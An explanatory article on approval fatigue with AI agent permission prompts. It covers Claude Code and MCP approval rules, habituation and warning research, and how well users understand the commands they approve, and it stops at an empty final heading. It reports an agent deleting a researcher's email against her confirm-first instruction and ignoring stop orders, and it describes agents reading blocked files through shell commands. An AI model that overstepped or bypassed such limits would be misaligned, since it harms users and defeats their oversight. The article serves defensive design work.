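# Approval fatigue: does asking users to approve each action of an AI agent still mean anything?

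## What an approval prompt is and what it is for

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands), a web browser or a mail account. Since a tool call can delete a file or spend money, the software around the model often asks the user to allow or deny the call before running it. This request is an approval prompt. Under per-action consent, each consequential action needs its own approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found some form of approval prompt in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined.

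A single programming task can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny, whatever its cause, when people must answer many of them. Whether a yes from a tired or inattentive user still protects anyone, and whether it still amounts to permission, depends on what a prompt does.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to free up disk space in a project. The model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces text, part of which names a tool and gives its input, such as the shell and the command `rm -r build ../cache`. This command would delete a folder called "build" and another called "cache" that is outside the project. Nothing runs until a separate program, which connects the model to the shell, reads the proposed call and determines what happens to it.

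In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a tool call passes through several checks. The first are hooks, which are scripts added by a user or an employer that can refuse a call or pass it on. Claude Code then checks its permission rules. A deny rule blocks a tool, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run without one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the rules in that order and stops at the first match, so a deny rule overrides the other two and an ask rule overrides an allow rule. The deny and ask rules still apply when a hook returns "allow".

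*Permissions*, the software company Docker's rules for its own agents, puts allow rules before ask rules. A call that matches both therefore runs without a prompt in Docker's software but raises one in Claude Code.

If no rule covers the deletion, a prompt appears with the command in it, and the agent waits. The programmer can allow the command once, allow it from now on, or deny it, and can attach a note for the model. If she allows it, the program passes the command to the shell, which deletes both folders. If she denies it, the command does not run. The lasting option also creates a standing permission, so the rule check approves later calls of that kind without prompting her. Anthropic offers this option only where the prompt can display everything it would permit.

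So a person sees only the actions that the rules haven't settled. Some remain because judging them takes knowledge that no list of forbidden commands contains. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule can instantly check whether a file is inside the project folder, but deciding whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files requires knowing how this user works.

When Claude has access to a Gmail account, it asks by default before sending a message, though the user can turn this off, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. It can move mail to the trash but cannot permanently delete it, even if the user approves.

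When an agent makes a purchase, the service that charges the money may be the one that asks for approval. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. In the July 2026 version, a service can respond to a call by requesting input from the user. The agent's software then asks the user and resends the call with the reply. In the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gave two uses for this: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data.

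### Why the software has to do the asking

All of this assumes that a program actually holds the call back. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had no such safeguard in February 2026 when she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue told the agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

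According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to fit the amount of text the model can process. By her account, her instruction was lost in compaction. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages and kept going despite her orders to stop, until she shut down its processes.

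The diagnosis is Yue's own. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said that it did and had broken it, which seems to conflict with her diagnosis. But her question had just restated the rule, so the answer is poor evidence of what text the model was working from while it trashed the mail.

In either version, "Confirm before acting" was only a sentence in the model's input. No program held each mailbox call until Yue answered, so she did not have the approval prompts she had asked for. Yan (2026) uses her case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to make the point that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Wang and colleagues write that relying on the instruction files many agents read at the start of a session is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". OpenClaw's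 remedy was to write Yue's rule into its memory file. That may be more reliable than a remark in a long conversation, but it is still text that the model may not follow.

According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions influence what the model tries to do, while permission rules, which the program applies, determine what it can do. For agents that use everyday services, Yan built a program that intercepts every tool call before it goes out. It sorts tools by consequence (spending, sending, deleting and so on) and applies the user's rule for that consequence, or the strictest rule if several match. If the sorting fails or has low confidence, the program prompts the user.

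Enforcement has its own weakness here, because Yan's program relies on a language model to sort the tools, and that model receives only the name, description and input format that each tool's supplier provides. A misleading description can lead the model to label a dangerous tool harmless, and the program will then enforce the wrong rule.

A single enforced prompt for the whole batch would very likely have saved Yue's mail. With one prompt per message, she would have faced several hundred questions about old email, and it is less clear what she would have done by the two hundredth.

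### What the Model Context Protocol asks for

Because so many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its specification is the closest thing to a common rule on human approval. According to the current version of *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 28 July 2026), "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call, for reasons of trust, safety and security. Applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, show visibly when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. The software on the agent's side SHOULD also ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and SHOULD show the tool's inputs before sending them to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks.

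In MCP's documents, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The words have this force only in capitals. The page says that services MUST validate inputs and limit the rate of calls, and that the agent's software MUST treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless the supplier is trusted. But every provision about the human uses SHOULD, and the page adds that the protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user.

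The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview for the previous version, uses stronger language, stating that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The overview for the newer design repeats the sentence. But this "must" is in lower case, so by the documents' own convention it is a principle and not a formal requirement. Both overviews also acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce its principles. An agent that never asked for its user's consent would be ignoring strong advice, but it could still use the protocol.

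### Two jobs

Approval prompts are meant to catch bad actions, such as a command that wipes the wrong folder or a payment triggered by instructions an attacker hid in an email. They are also meant to authorize good ones. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents, lists safety and compliance as separate reasons for approval, and its main example is mostly about compliance. An agent receives an expense claim, checks that the amount is above zero, and then pauses for up to seven days until someone approves it. The software records who approved it and when. If nobody answers, the claim fails without being paid and goes to a manager.

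If every claim that passes through such a system is in order, the approvals catch no bad claims. They still serve a purpose, because the company wants someone with the right to spend its money to have agreed to spend it.

The jobs also differ in who can do them. Any competent reviewer, possibly another model, can catch a bad action, but only the person whose money, mailbox or reputation the action uses, or someone acting for that person, can authorize it. Even perfect detection of malicious commands would not establish whether the user wants to buy a particular flight.

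An action can be harmless without being authorized. In Yan's study, the simulated agent reads financial or personal records that its task did not call for. Even if no harm results, this is clearly overreach, meaning an action by the agent that goes beyond what the user asked for.

### When a yes means something

The prompt can do either job only if the click reflects a judgement. The programmer with the two folders has to notice the request, which she may not do if she has pressed the same key forty times that afternoon. She has to understand it, which here means seeing that the two dots in `../cache` point outside the project. She also has to weigh it, by considering whether other projects use that cache. Someone can understand a command and still approve it because the last thirty were fine.

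She also has to be free to refuse. The deny button is always there, but she is less free to use it if refusing stalls the work an hour before a deadline, or if the same request returns each time she denies it. Finally, she has to know whether her answer covers this command once, this command every time, or every command that begins the same way.

These conditions can be met to different degrees, and nobody needs to deliberate over a command that lists the files in a folder. They also matter differently to the two jobs. A reviewer who understands a command and refuses it has caught it, even if she misunderstands the scope of her other answers. Scope is central to authorization, because agreeing to one deletion does not mean agreeing to the next. MCP's recommendations address noticing (the visible signs), understanding (the tool's inputs) and refusing (the ability to deny). No protocol can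 make a user weigh a decision, and each product decides for itself how much a yes covers.

### Three rates

Weighing is hard to observe from outside, so researchers and companies count answers. The approval rate is the share of all prompts that people approve. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unwanted requests that the reviewer, human or machine, refuses. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful or unwanted. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. Here is how four imaginary reviewers might do:

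| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Refuses the wrong ones | 0 | 10 | 99% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Wary but fallible | 6 | 34 | 96% | 60% |

The flawless reviewer and the one who catches nothing have the same approval rate. The reason is simple arithmetic. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then:

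approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

When *b* is 1%, a user who catches every bad request has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than a user who catches none. A few needless refusals would hide that difference. Users can therefore approve nearly everything and still review requests very well, provided that bad requests are rare.

When overreach is common, a 95% approval rate means the reviewer is missing most of it. Yan's participants supervised 18 actions, of which 7 (39%) were overreach, so a flawless reviewer would have approved 61%. Anyone who approved 95% of requests at that base rate would have caught at most 13% of the overreach.

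A company can calculate its approval rate from its logs. The base rate of bad requests is much harder to measure, because somebody would have to judge each request, and some of the harm may surface late or never. Experimenters know the base rate because they plant the bad requests themselves, usually at a much higher rate than users are likely to see in ordinary work.

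## How repetition wears down attention to prompts

Computers asked people to confirm things long before AI agents did. Browsers warn about suspicious websites, phones ask whether an app may use the microphone, and hospital software interrupts doctors who prescribe two drugs that interact badly. People dismiss many of these messages unread, and researchers have studied why for about two decades. Their experiments didn't involve AI agents, but they show what happens when a program keeps interrupting someone with a question whose answer is nearly always yes. A programmer who has pressed the same key to approve an agent's actions forty times in an afternoon is in the same position.

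### Four causes behind one word

A user may scrutinize prompts less because she is tired, as the word "fatigue" suggests, or for reasons that have little to do with tiredness, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The best-studied cause is habituation, a simple form of learning in which a response weakens when its stimulus keeps recurring without consequence. It involves no decision to ignore the stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) adopts the theory that the brain builds a model of a stimulus on first exposure, automatically compares later stimuli with that model, and responds less when they match. By the fortieth prompt, the programmer may recognize the box without taking in the command inside it.

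Workload can also tire the user. After a long day she has less energy for everything, including kinds of prompts she has never seen before.

A user may also have learned to distrust the prompts. She notices the request and perhaps reads it, but assumes the command is harmless because the last fifty were. Researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. Unlike habituation, it is a judgement about how often the prompts matter, and that judgement may be correct.

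Finally, people become less vigilant for rare events the longer they watch, even when the work is light. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers follow a pointer around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. An approval prompt alerts the user when it appears, unlike Mackworth's jumps. But someone who reads hundreds of harmless prompts to find a bad one is doing a similar task, and bad requests are harder to spot because they are rare, even before vigilance declines.

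These causes lead to different predictions:

| Cause | Attention falls with | Would a new look help? | Would a break help? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Showings of this prompt or similar ones | Yes | Partly | Show it less often; make serious requests look or work differently |
| Workload | Total work done, prompts or not | Hardly | Yes | Give each person less to do |
| Learned distrust | The share of past prompts that proved needless | Not for long | No | Stop asking needless questions |
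| Vigilance decline | Time on watch without a pause | A little | Yes | Shorten the watch or change the reviewer |

A long coding session usually brings more prompts, more work, more needless questions and more time spent monitoring the agent. Any of these could explain why refusals fall as a session goes on, so a log showing that fall is not enough to identify the cause. To tell the four apart, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others steady.

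### Watching attention fade

Until about 2015, researchers mostly inferred habituation from behaviour, presuming that people who ignored warnings had got used to them. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for it directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

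The group also tested a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. If the brain responds less to whatever matches its model, a warning that keeps changing should match less well. People habituated substantially less to the changing warning than to a conventional one, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse cursor movements. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), from the same laboratory, compared twelve ways of changing a warning in a scanning study of 25 people. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom as it appeared.

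A single scanning session can't show whether attention recovers overnight, which would make habituation matter much less, or whether people get used to the changes themselves when warnings vary. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day, each person saw 20 warnings that never changed, four times each, and another 20 in four different versions. They also saw pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day. The new pictures let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness, since a tired person should respond less to new pictures as well as old ones.

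Within each day, the brain's visual areas responded less with every repetition. Over the week, the average number of points people's eyes rested on during a viewing fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The changing warnings lost attention more slowly, though only modestly so in the eye-tracking data. In the fitted model, each further showing within a day reduced the number of these points by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and 0.20 for a changing one. Over the week, the decline was about a fifth slower for changing warnings.

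Attention recovered only partly after a night without warnings. On average, people regained 0.37 resting points by the first showing the next morning, roughly half of what they had lost over four showings in a day. In the brain scans, recovery was clear up to the fourth day and no longer significant on the fifth. Attention to changing warnings recovered no better than attention to fixed ones. So a user who comes back to her agent in the morning will probably look a little harder at the first few prompts than at the end of the previous day, but less hard than on the first morning she used it.

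This evidence is limited because participants lay in a scanner, saw warnings 160 times a day among other pictures, and only had to rate how severe each warning seemed. People may look less at a familiar warning without obeying it less, since someone who recognizes it at a glance and has already decided to heed it can safely stop reading it.

### Three weeks of app permissions

To find out whether looking at warnings less leads to worse decisions, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students it had no connection with the researchers. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose three apps from a list of ten, install them on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested permission to charge purchases to their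 credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. All the students passed a quiz on these four permissions before starting, and the instructions said they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The researchers analysed 102 students who took part on at least seven days. These students saw 7,248 warnings in total, of which 2,695 contained a forbidden permission, a base rate of about 37%. At the start, they refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, this catch rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and to 76% among those whose warnings changed appearance.

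This experiment is more relevant to AI agents than the scanner experiment for two reasons. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, whereas a coding agent can produce dozens of prompts in a single task. The warning's text also changed with each app while its frame stayed the same, and approval prompts have the same form. The changing text did not keep the students reading, so a new command in each prompt may not keep a programmer reading either.

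The researchers consider an explanation other than habituation. Because no student was harmed by installing a forbidden app, students may have learned from experience that the warnings meant nothing. They respond that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the group with changing warnings kept refusing at a high rate.

The reply holds for the gap between the groups, because a student who had concluded that the permissions were harmless would have no reason to change her mind when the warning appeared in red. It does not hold for the 11 points that even the second group lost. That loss may come from habituation to the changing design, learned distrust, or boredom with an assigned chore, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

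The evidence on breaks is also weaker here than in the scanner. In the fitted model, the odds of refusing a risky warning were about twice as high when it came after a day or more away. Vance and colleagues count this as significant, but their standard error is consistent with anything from no effect to nearly five times the odds.

### Making people handle the text

When people stop reading a familiar dialog box, a designer can require them to deal with the important words before they continue. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several such designs in *Your Attention Please* (2013). In the swipe design, the user had to move the mouse across the key text from left to right before the "yes" button would work. Another design required the user to type the text. Others delayed the button while an animation drew attention to the text or slowly revealed it.

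In a test of habituation, 872 people recruited online spent up to five minutes answering the same pop-up as many times as they could. One line in the pop-up showed how many they had dismissed, which was of no use to them. After a while, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With the plain pop-up, 14% of people pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did, even though it later switched to capital letters. Yellow text on a black background, which follows American guidance for safety signs, did about as badly. With the designs that held back the "yes" button, between 44% and 74% noticed the instruction at once, and the design that required typing did best.

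Everyone in that test had seen the pop-up many times, so it could not show how much repetition had reduced their attention. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) therefore added groups who saw the pop-up only a few times before the change. With the plain pop-up, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after a few. With the two designs that made people act on the text itself, repetition made no difference, and the researchers concluded that these designs appeared resilient to habituation.

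Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, ran the experiment again with the original software, and their results are less encouraging. They kept the plain pop-up and the swipe design, and dropped the longest period of repetition, which is why the full threefold fall does not appear below. The percentages, calculated from the counts they report for both studies, are the shares of people who pressed "No" the first time:

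| Pop-ups seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, replication | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The swipe design worked better than the plain one in both studies. But in the replication its effect fell by a third between one showing and twenty, and with around 90 people in each group, a fall of that size is unlikely to be chance. Swiping is a small movement that people can learn, and in the 2013 study the median time fell from 37 seconds on the first swipe to under five seconds after practice. People got faster partly because they no longer needed instructions, and perhaps partly because they had stopped reading the prompt.

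Busse and colleagues also thought that the original task was too artificial, because wrong clicks had no consequences. In a larger experiment, they asked 1,236 participants to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and decline those signed "Unknown". Two of the three groups earned money for each correct opening, 2.5 cents in one group and 10 cents in the other, up to 50 cents in total. Participants in these groups lost it all if they opened a single bad message, though the researchers offered everyone the full amount in the end. The share of wrong choices was 12 percentage points lower with the small reward and 14 points lower with the large one than in the third group. Twenty repetitions at the start raised the share of wrong choices by 16 points, and the swipe design cancelled almost all of that rise.

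Money did not improve every measure, since people offered the small reward did not consistently last longer before their first mistake. Still, the experiment suggests that an immediate and visible loss can prevent some of the effect of repetition. People who approve an agent's actions seldom face such a loss. A programmer who approves a command that leaks a password may learn of the leak weeks later, when nothing connects it to the approval.

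Handling the text ensures only that the person has seen it. In another experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to try out online games, one of which seemed to need new software. For some, the installation box named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". With the plain box, 53 of 87 people installed it, almost the same proportion as installed software from the real Microsoft. When people had to type the publisher's name, 31 of 96 still installed it, and 23 of those 31 could later pick out the misspelled name from a list. These 23 had noticed the clue but misjudged it and gone ahead. In pilot tests, people who did this often explained that their antivirus software would protect them.

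Friction also makes people refuse requests they would have been right to accept. When the box asked them to let a game store a harmless cookie, 47 of 82 people agreed with the plain design, but only 7 of 30 did when they had to type. Making people wait ten seconds instead of five before the button worked reduced grants of the harmless permission as much as grants of a dangerous one. The longer wait deterred people because it was inconvenient, and a user who refuses an agent's request for that reason has not reviewed it.

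Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) told participants in a laboratory study that others could read their answers to a warning, and the participants resisted habituation. Busse and colleagues consider the extra auditing too laborious for much of everyday internet use. It may be more practical in a company that already records who approved what.

### How harmless prompts wear out serious ones

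In the cases discussed so far, the important message was the same one people had seen repeatedly. Psychologists have long known that a response that has weakened to one stimulus also weakens to others that resemble it, which they call generalization. A serious request of a new kind may therefore not get a fresh look if it resembles earlier ones.

An early sign of this effect outside the laboratory came from *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), an experiment that varied the wording and buttons of a consent request shown to some 80,000 users of an online anonymity tool. People were more likely to agree the more the request looked like a software licence agreement, which nearly everybody accepts unread in order to install a program. Wording that stressed that the choice was voluntary lowered consent. The likeliest explanation is habit, formed over years of accepting licence agreements,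 but the study did not measure attention, and people may also have assumed that a request in that form was compulsory.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested the idea with an online experiment. People who had grown used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to heed it. The researchers attribute this carry-over to generalization rather than tiredness. It was stronger when the warning looked and felt more like the notification, whereas tiredness should make people careless with any warning.

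In a longer study with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) from the same group report three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging. They argue that generalization works below awareness, so people may ignore a warning even when they could say how it differs from a notification. This suggests that training may not be enough, since a programmer can know that deleting a folder is more serious than listing its contents and still respond to both prompts in the same way. In these experiments, the effect was smaller when warnings differed from notifications, either in how they looked or in what the person had to do to answer them.

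Most agents ask for permission to list files and to delete them in the same box, with the same choices and the same key for yes, so each time users approve a harmless action, they also practice approving a harmful one. The experiments suggest that the prompt for a deletion outside the project folder should look different and require a different response, such as typing the folder's name.

That remedy works only if the software can identify serious requests, and a sorting program like Yan's can be misled. Users would be less likely than before to catch a deletion shown in the harmless style, because they would have learned that only the other style needs care. The special treatment also has to stay rare, because people will get used to typing if half of all prompts require it.

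### Alerts in the clinic

Hospitals have had this problem for longer than software companies, and on a larger scale. When a doctor enters a prescription or opens a patient's record, the software may warn of an allergy, a drug interaction or an overdue test. Doctors override most of these alerts, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue". In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) noted that the term covers more than one mechanism and tried to separate them.

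The study used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013 to test three explanations for alert fatigue. If workload were the cause, clinicians with more patients and more visits should accept fewer alerts. If clinicians became desensitized with exposure, they should accept a newly introduced alert often at first and less often over time. If they were struggling to pick out the useful alerts from the useless ones, acceptance should fall as the number of alerts per visit rose, and as more of them repeated what the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

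The amount of work made no difference, but the likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders were repeats. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

That last result seems to contradict the laboratory studies, and it deserves some weight because it comes from professionals doing their real jobs over several years. Habituation may matter less when a message concerns a particular patient in the room. Alternatively, habituation may have generalized, so that clinicians who had seen thousands of similar reminders were already habituated to a new one before it first appeared, which would leave no early peak to decline from. The records don't show which explanation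 is correct.

They are also observational, and they count acceptances without showing whether the clinician was right. A doctor who overrides a reminder because she dealt with it at the last visit has made no mistake. The finding about repeats therefore fits learned distrust at least as well as habituation, and it suggests a problem that changes of colour and animation cannot fix. A coding agent that asks for the fifth time in an afternoon whether it may run the same tests gives its user no new information. Making that request more noticeable would take attention that the user may need for the next prompt, which might be about something else.

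## Whether people can understand what they are asked to approve

Even if the programmer who wants to free up disk space is rested, has an hour to spare and reads every word of the prompt, she still has to work out what `rm -r build ../cache` will do to her files. If she can't, she will decide on other grounds, such as how well the agent has done so far or how alarming the command looks. Phone and browser makers faced this problem years before agent developers did, though they asked people much simpler questions.

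### What phone owners made of permission lists

In 2011, Google did not review the apps in its Android store. Instead, the phone listed the permissions an app requested, and the owner could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Each entry had a large category heading such as "Phone calls", a smaller label for the exact permission, and a longer explanation that opened when the owner tapped the entry.

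*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and interviews with 25 others, whom the researchers also watched installing apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observed sessions, the researchers asked people to find a coupon app and, after they had passed its permission page, asked them to describe that page. Four of 24 had looked at the permissions, almost the same share as in the survey. Ten had not looked but knew that such lists existed, and three of these said they used to read them and had stopped. The other ten had never noticed one.

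Attention was only part of the problem. Many people had a rough idea of what a permission allowed but were wrong about its limits. Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and 8 of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one. By that standard, people got 21% of the questions right on average, though just over half of all answers included at least one correct choice.

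The headings caused many of these errors, even though they were short and free of jargon. One permission, which let an app place phone calls, appeared under "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card (32%) as thought it allowed calls (35%). Another, under "Phone calls", let an app read the phone's number and identity. None of the twenty interviewees who had an app with this permission described it correctly, and several believed it let the app listen to their conversations.

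The researchers then asked each interviewee whether a particular app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One person who answered incorrectly had done some Android programming, but he did not know whether texting had its own permission and assumed that other permissions covered it. Android had 134 permissions at the time, and users cannot tell that a permission is missing from an app's list unless they know that the permission exists.

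Refusing an app because of its permissions did not prove that someone understood them. Five interviewees could describe a time when permissions had put them off an app, but two of the five did very badly at explaining what permissions meant. Only two people in the whole group paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had acted on them.

Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings state risks, not resources. "Full Internet access" names a resource and leaves the owner to imagine the consequences, whereas "use your data plan" names a consequence. Most agent prompts name resources, since they show a tool and its input. The researchers also thought that a few expert users might be enough to protect everyone else if their objections spread through app reviews, and six of the interviewees had learned about permissions that way. An agent's user has no such help, because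 the agent has only just written the command for her task and nobody else has seen it.

### Who clicks through browser warnings

Laboratory studies of browsers had given security researchers a similarly low opinion of users, and it became a commonplace that nearly everyone clicks through warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked the claim against 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. The browsers recorded whether people turned back or went on to the website. These are the shares who went on:

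| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. The older studies had tested warnings that browser makers later replaced, sometimes because of those studies. The laboratory setting also affected the results. In one experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments with approval prompts may be affected in the same way, because participants don't risk losing real files.

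Chrome's identity warning is the one case that fits the common belief, but many of the people who ignored it were probably right to. The warning appears when something is wrong with the certificate a website uses to prove its identity. The cause is often a clerical mistake, such as an expired certificate, and the browser usually can't distinguish a mistake from an attack. The warnings about malicious and fake sites, by contrast, were almost never false alarms, and people mostly heeded them. This pattern is what one would expect if people learn from experience which warnings matter.

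Part of the gap between 33% and 70% also comes from how the browsers worked. Firefox by default remembered that a user had accepted a website, while Chrome warned the user every time. Someone who turned back from one suspect site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The rate at which users approve an agent's actions likewise depends on whether the software remembers earlier answers.

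Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to pass and Chrome's took one, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks deterred many people. Chrome's warnings about malicious and fake sites took two clicks and stopped fewer people than Firefox's, which took one. Unlike typing or swiping across the key words, an extra click doesn't make people engage with the message.

These figures show whether people obeyed, not whether they understood. Of those who went past Chrome's identity warning, 47% did so within a second and a half. Some evidence suggests that people used the information in front of them. Chrome named the specific fault in the main text, and the share who went on ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for an issuer that the browser did not trust. Firefox named the fault only in a later dialog, and the share who confirmed that dialog hardly varied with the fault.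 People pressed Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details". If an agent prompt hides the full command behind a link, most users will probably never see it.

People also judge a request or warning by what they already know. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users clicked through a fifth of malware warnings on average, and that their browsing history affected whether they heeded one.

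Researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania later tried to improve the identity warning with opinionated design, in which the graphics promote the safest choice. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, this greatly increased the number of people who followed the advice. But relatively few people understood what the threat was or which of their data were at risk, whatever wording the researchers tried. The researchers called this disappointing, because they considered comprehension the more important goal.

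Steering people towards one choice works only if the designer knows which choice is right. With a suspect website, the safe choice is to leave, and people usually lose little by leaving. Agent prompts have no such default, because the right answer may depend on what the user wants. A design that pushed users towards "deny" would mostly stop work they had asked for. Browser makers could protect people without getting them to understand the danger, but designers of most agent prompts can't.

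### When the prompt shows a command and not its effect

The clearest record of what goes wrong with agents comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers counted the user's review among the causes in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that gave the command but not what the command would do to the files. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

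The 31 cases show that people misunderstand prompts outside the laboratory, and the examples show how. They don't mean that people misunderstand about one prompt in ten, because people write public reports when something goes wrong, not when a prompt works. An AI agent also did the first round of labelling for most of the reports, though the researchers reviewed its output by hand.

Some commands are hard to read. In one example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt contained a series of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, stopped with an error if it didn't, replaced the word, and then searched the file for both the old word and the new one. A reader fluent in shell could pick out the two important facts, that one word will change and that the file is outside the project, but other readers would find the commands unreadable.

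A short command can hide much of what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs the Python code in a file called `setup.py`. The prompt shows the file's name but not its contents, so the user approves whatever the file contains when it runs. An attacker may have planted the file in a project that the user downloaded, or the agent may have rewritten it a minute ago. Opening the file first helps, but its code can load other files or fetch more code from the internet, in which case the user has read only part of what will run.

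Ordinary build tools can also do things that the approval prompt doesn't show. Zhong and colleagues describe `cargo build`, which compiles Rust programs and runs scripts that come with the libraries those programs use. A malicious library's script could read the user's SSH key, which lets her log in to other computers. The prompt would show a routine build command that she has probably approved many times.

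Users can also misjudge what a refusal covers, much as the phone owners could not tell what an app was unable to do. Suppose a user blocks the agent's file-reading tool from opening a file of passwords. The agent can often still print the file with the shell command `cat`, because the rules for the file-reading tool don't apply to shell commands. Such gaps contributed to 77 of the reports.

A better prompt would describe a command's effects, but software can't reliably work these out from the command's text. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the disk that records what a command changes and holds the changes back until the user has reviewed them. In their example, an agent runs a script called `evil.sh`. The review shows that the script added an attacker's key to the file that controls who may log in, deleted a security log, and moved itself to a place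 from which the shell would start it again. A user needs some knowledge to see why a new login key is dangerous, but much less than she would need to predict from the command that the key would be added.

Holding changes back doesn't protect secrets, because nobody can undo a read. YoloFS therefore asks before the agent reads a secret, and its prompt names the file and the operation, for example a request to read the SSH key. This is close to the "risks, not resources" that Felt and colleagues wanted prompts to describe. But YoloFS covers only files, so it can't recall an email the agent has sent. Whatever a prompt displays, the approval means little unless the software runs exactly the action the user approved.

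### When every step is permitted

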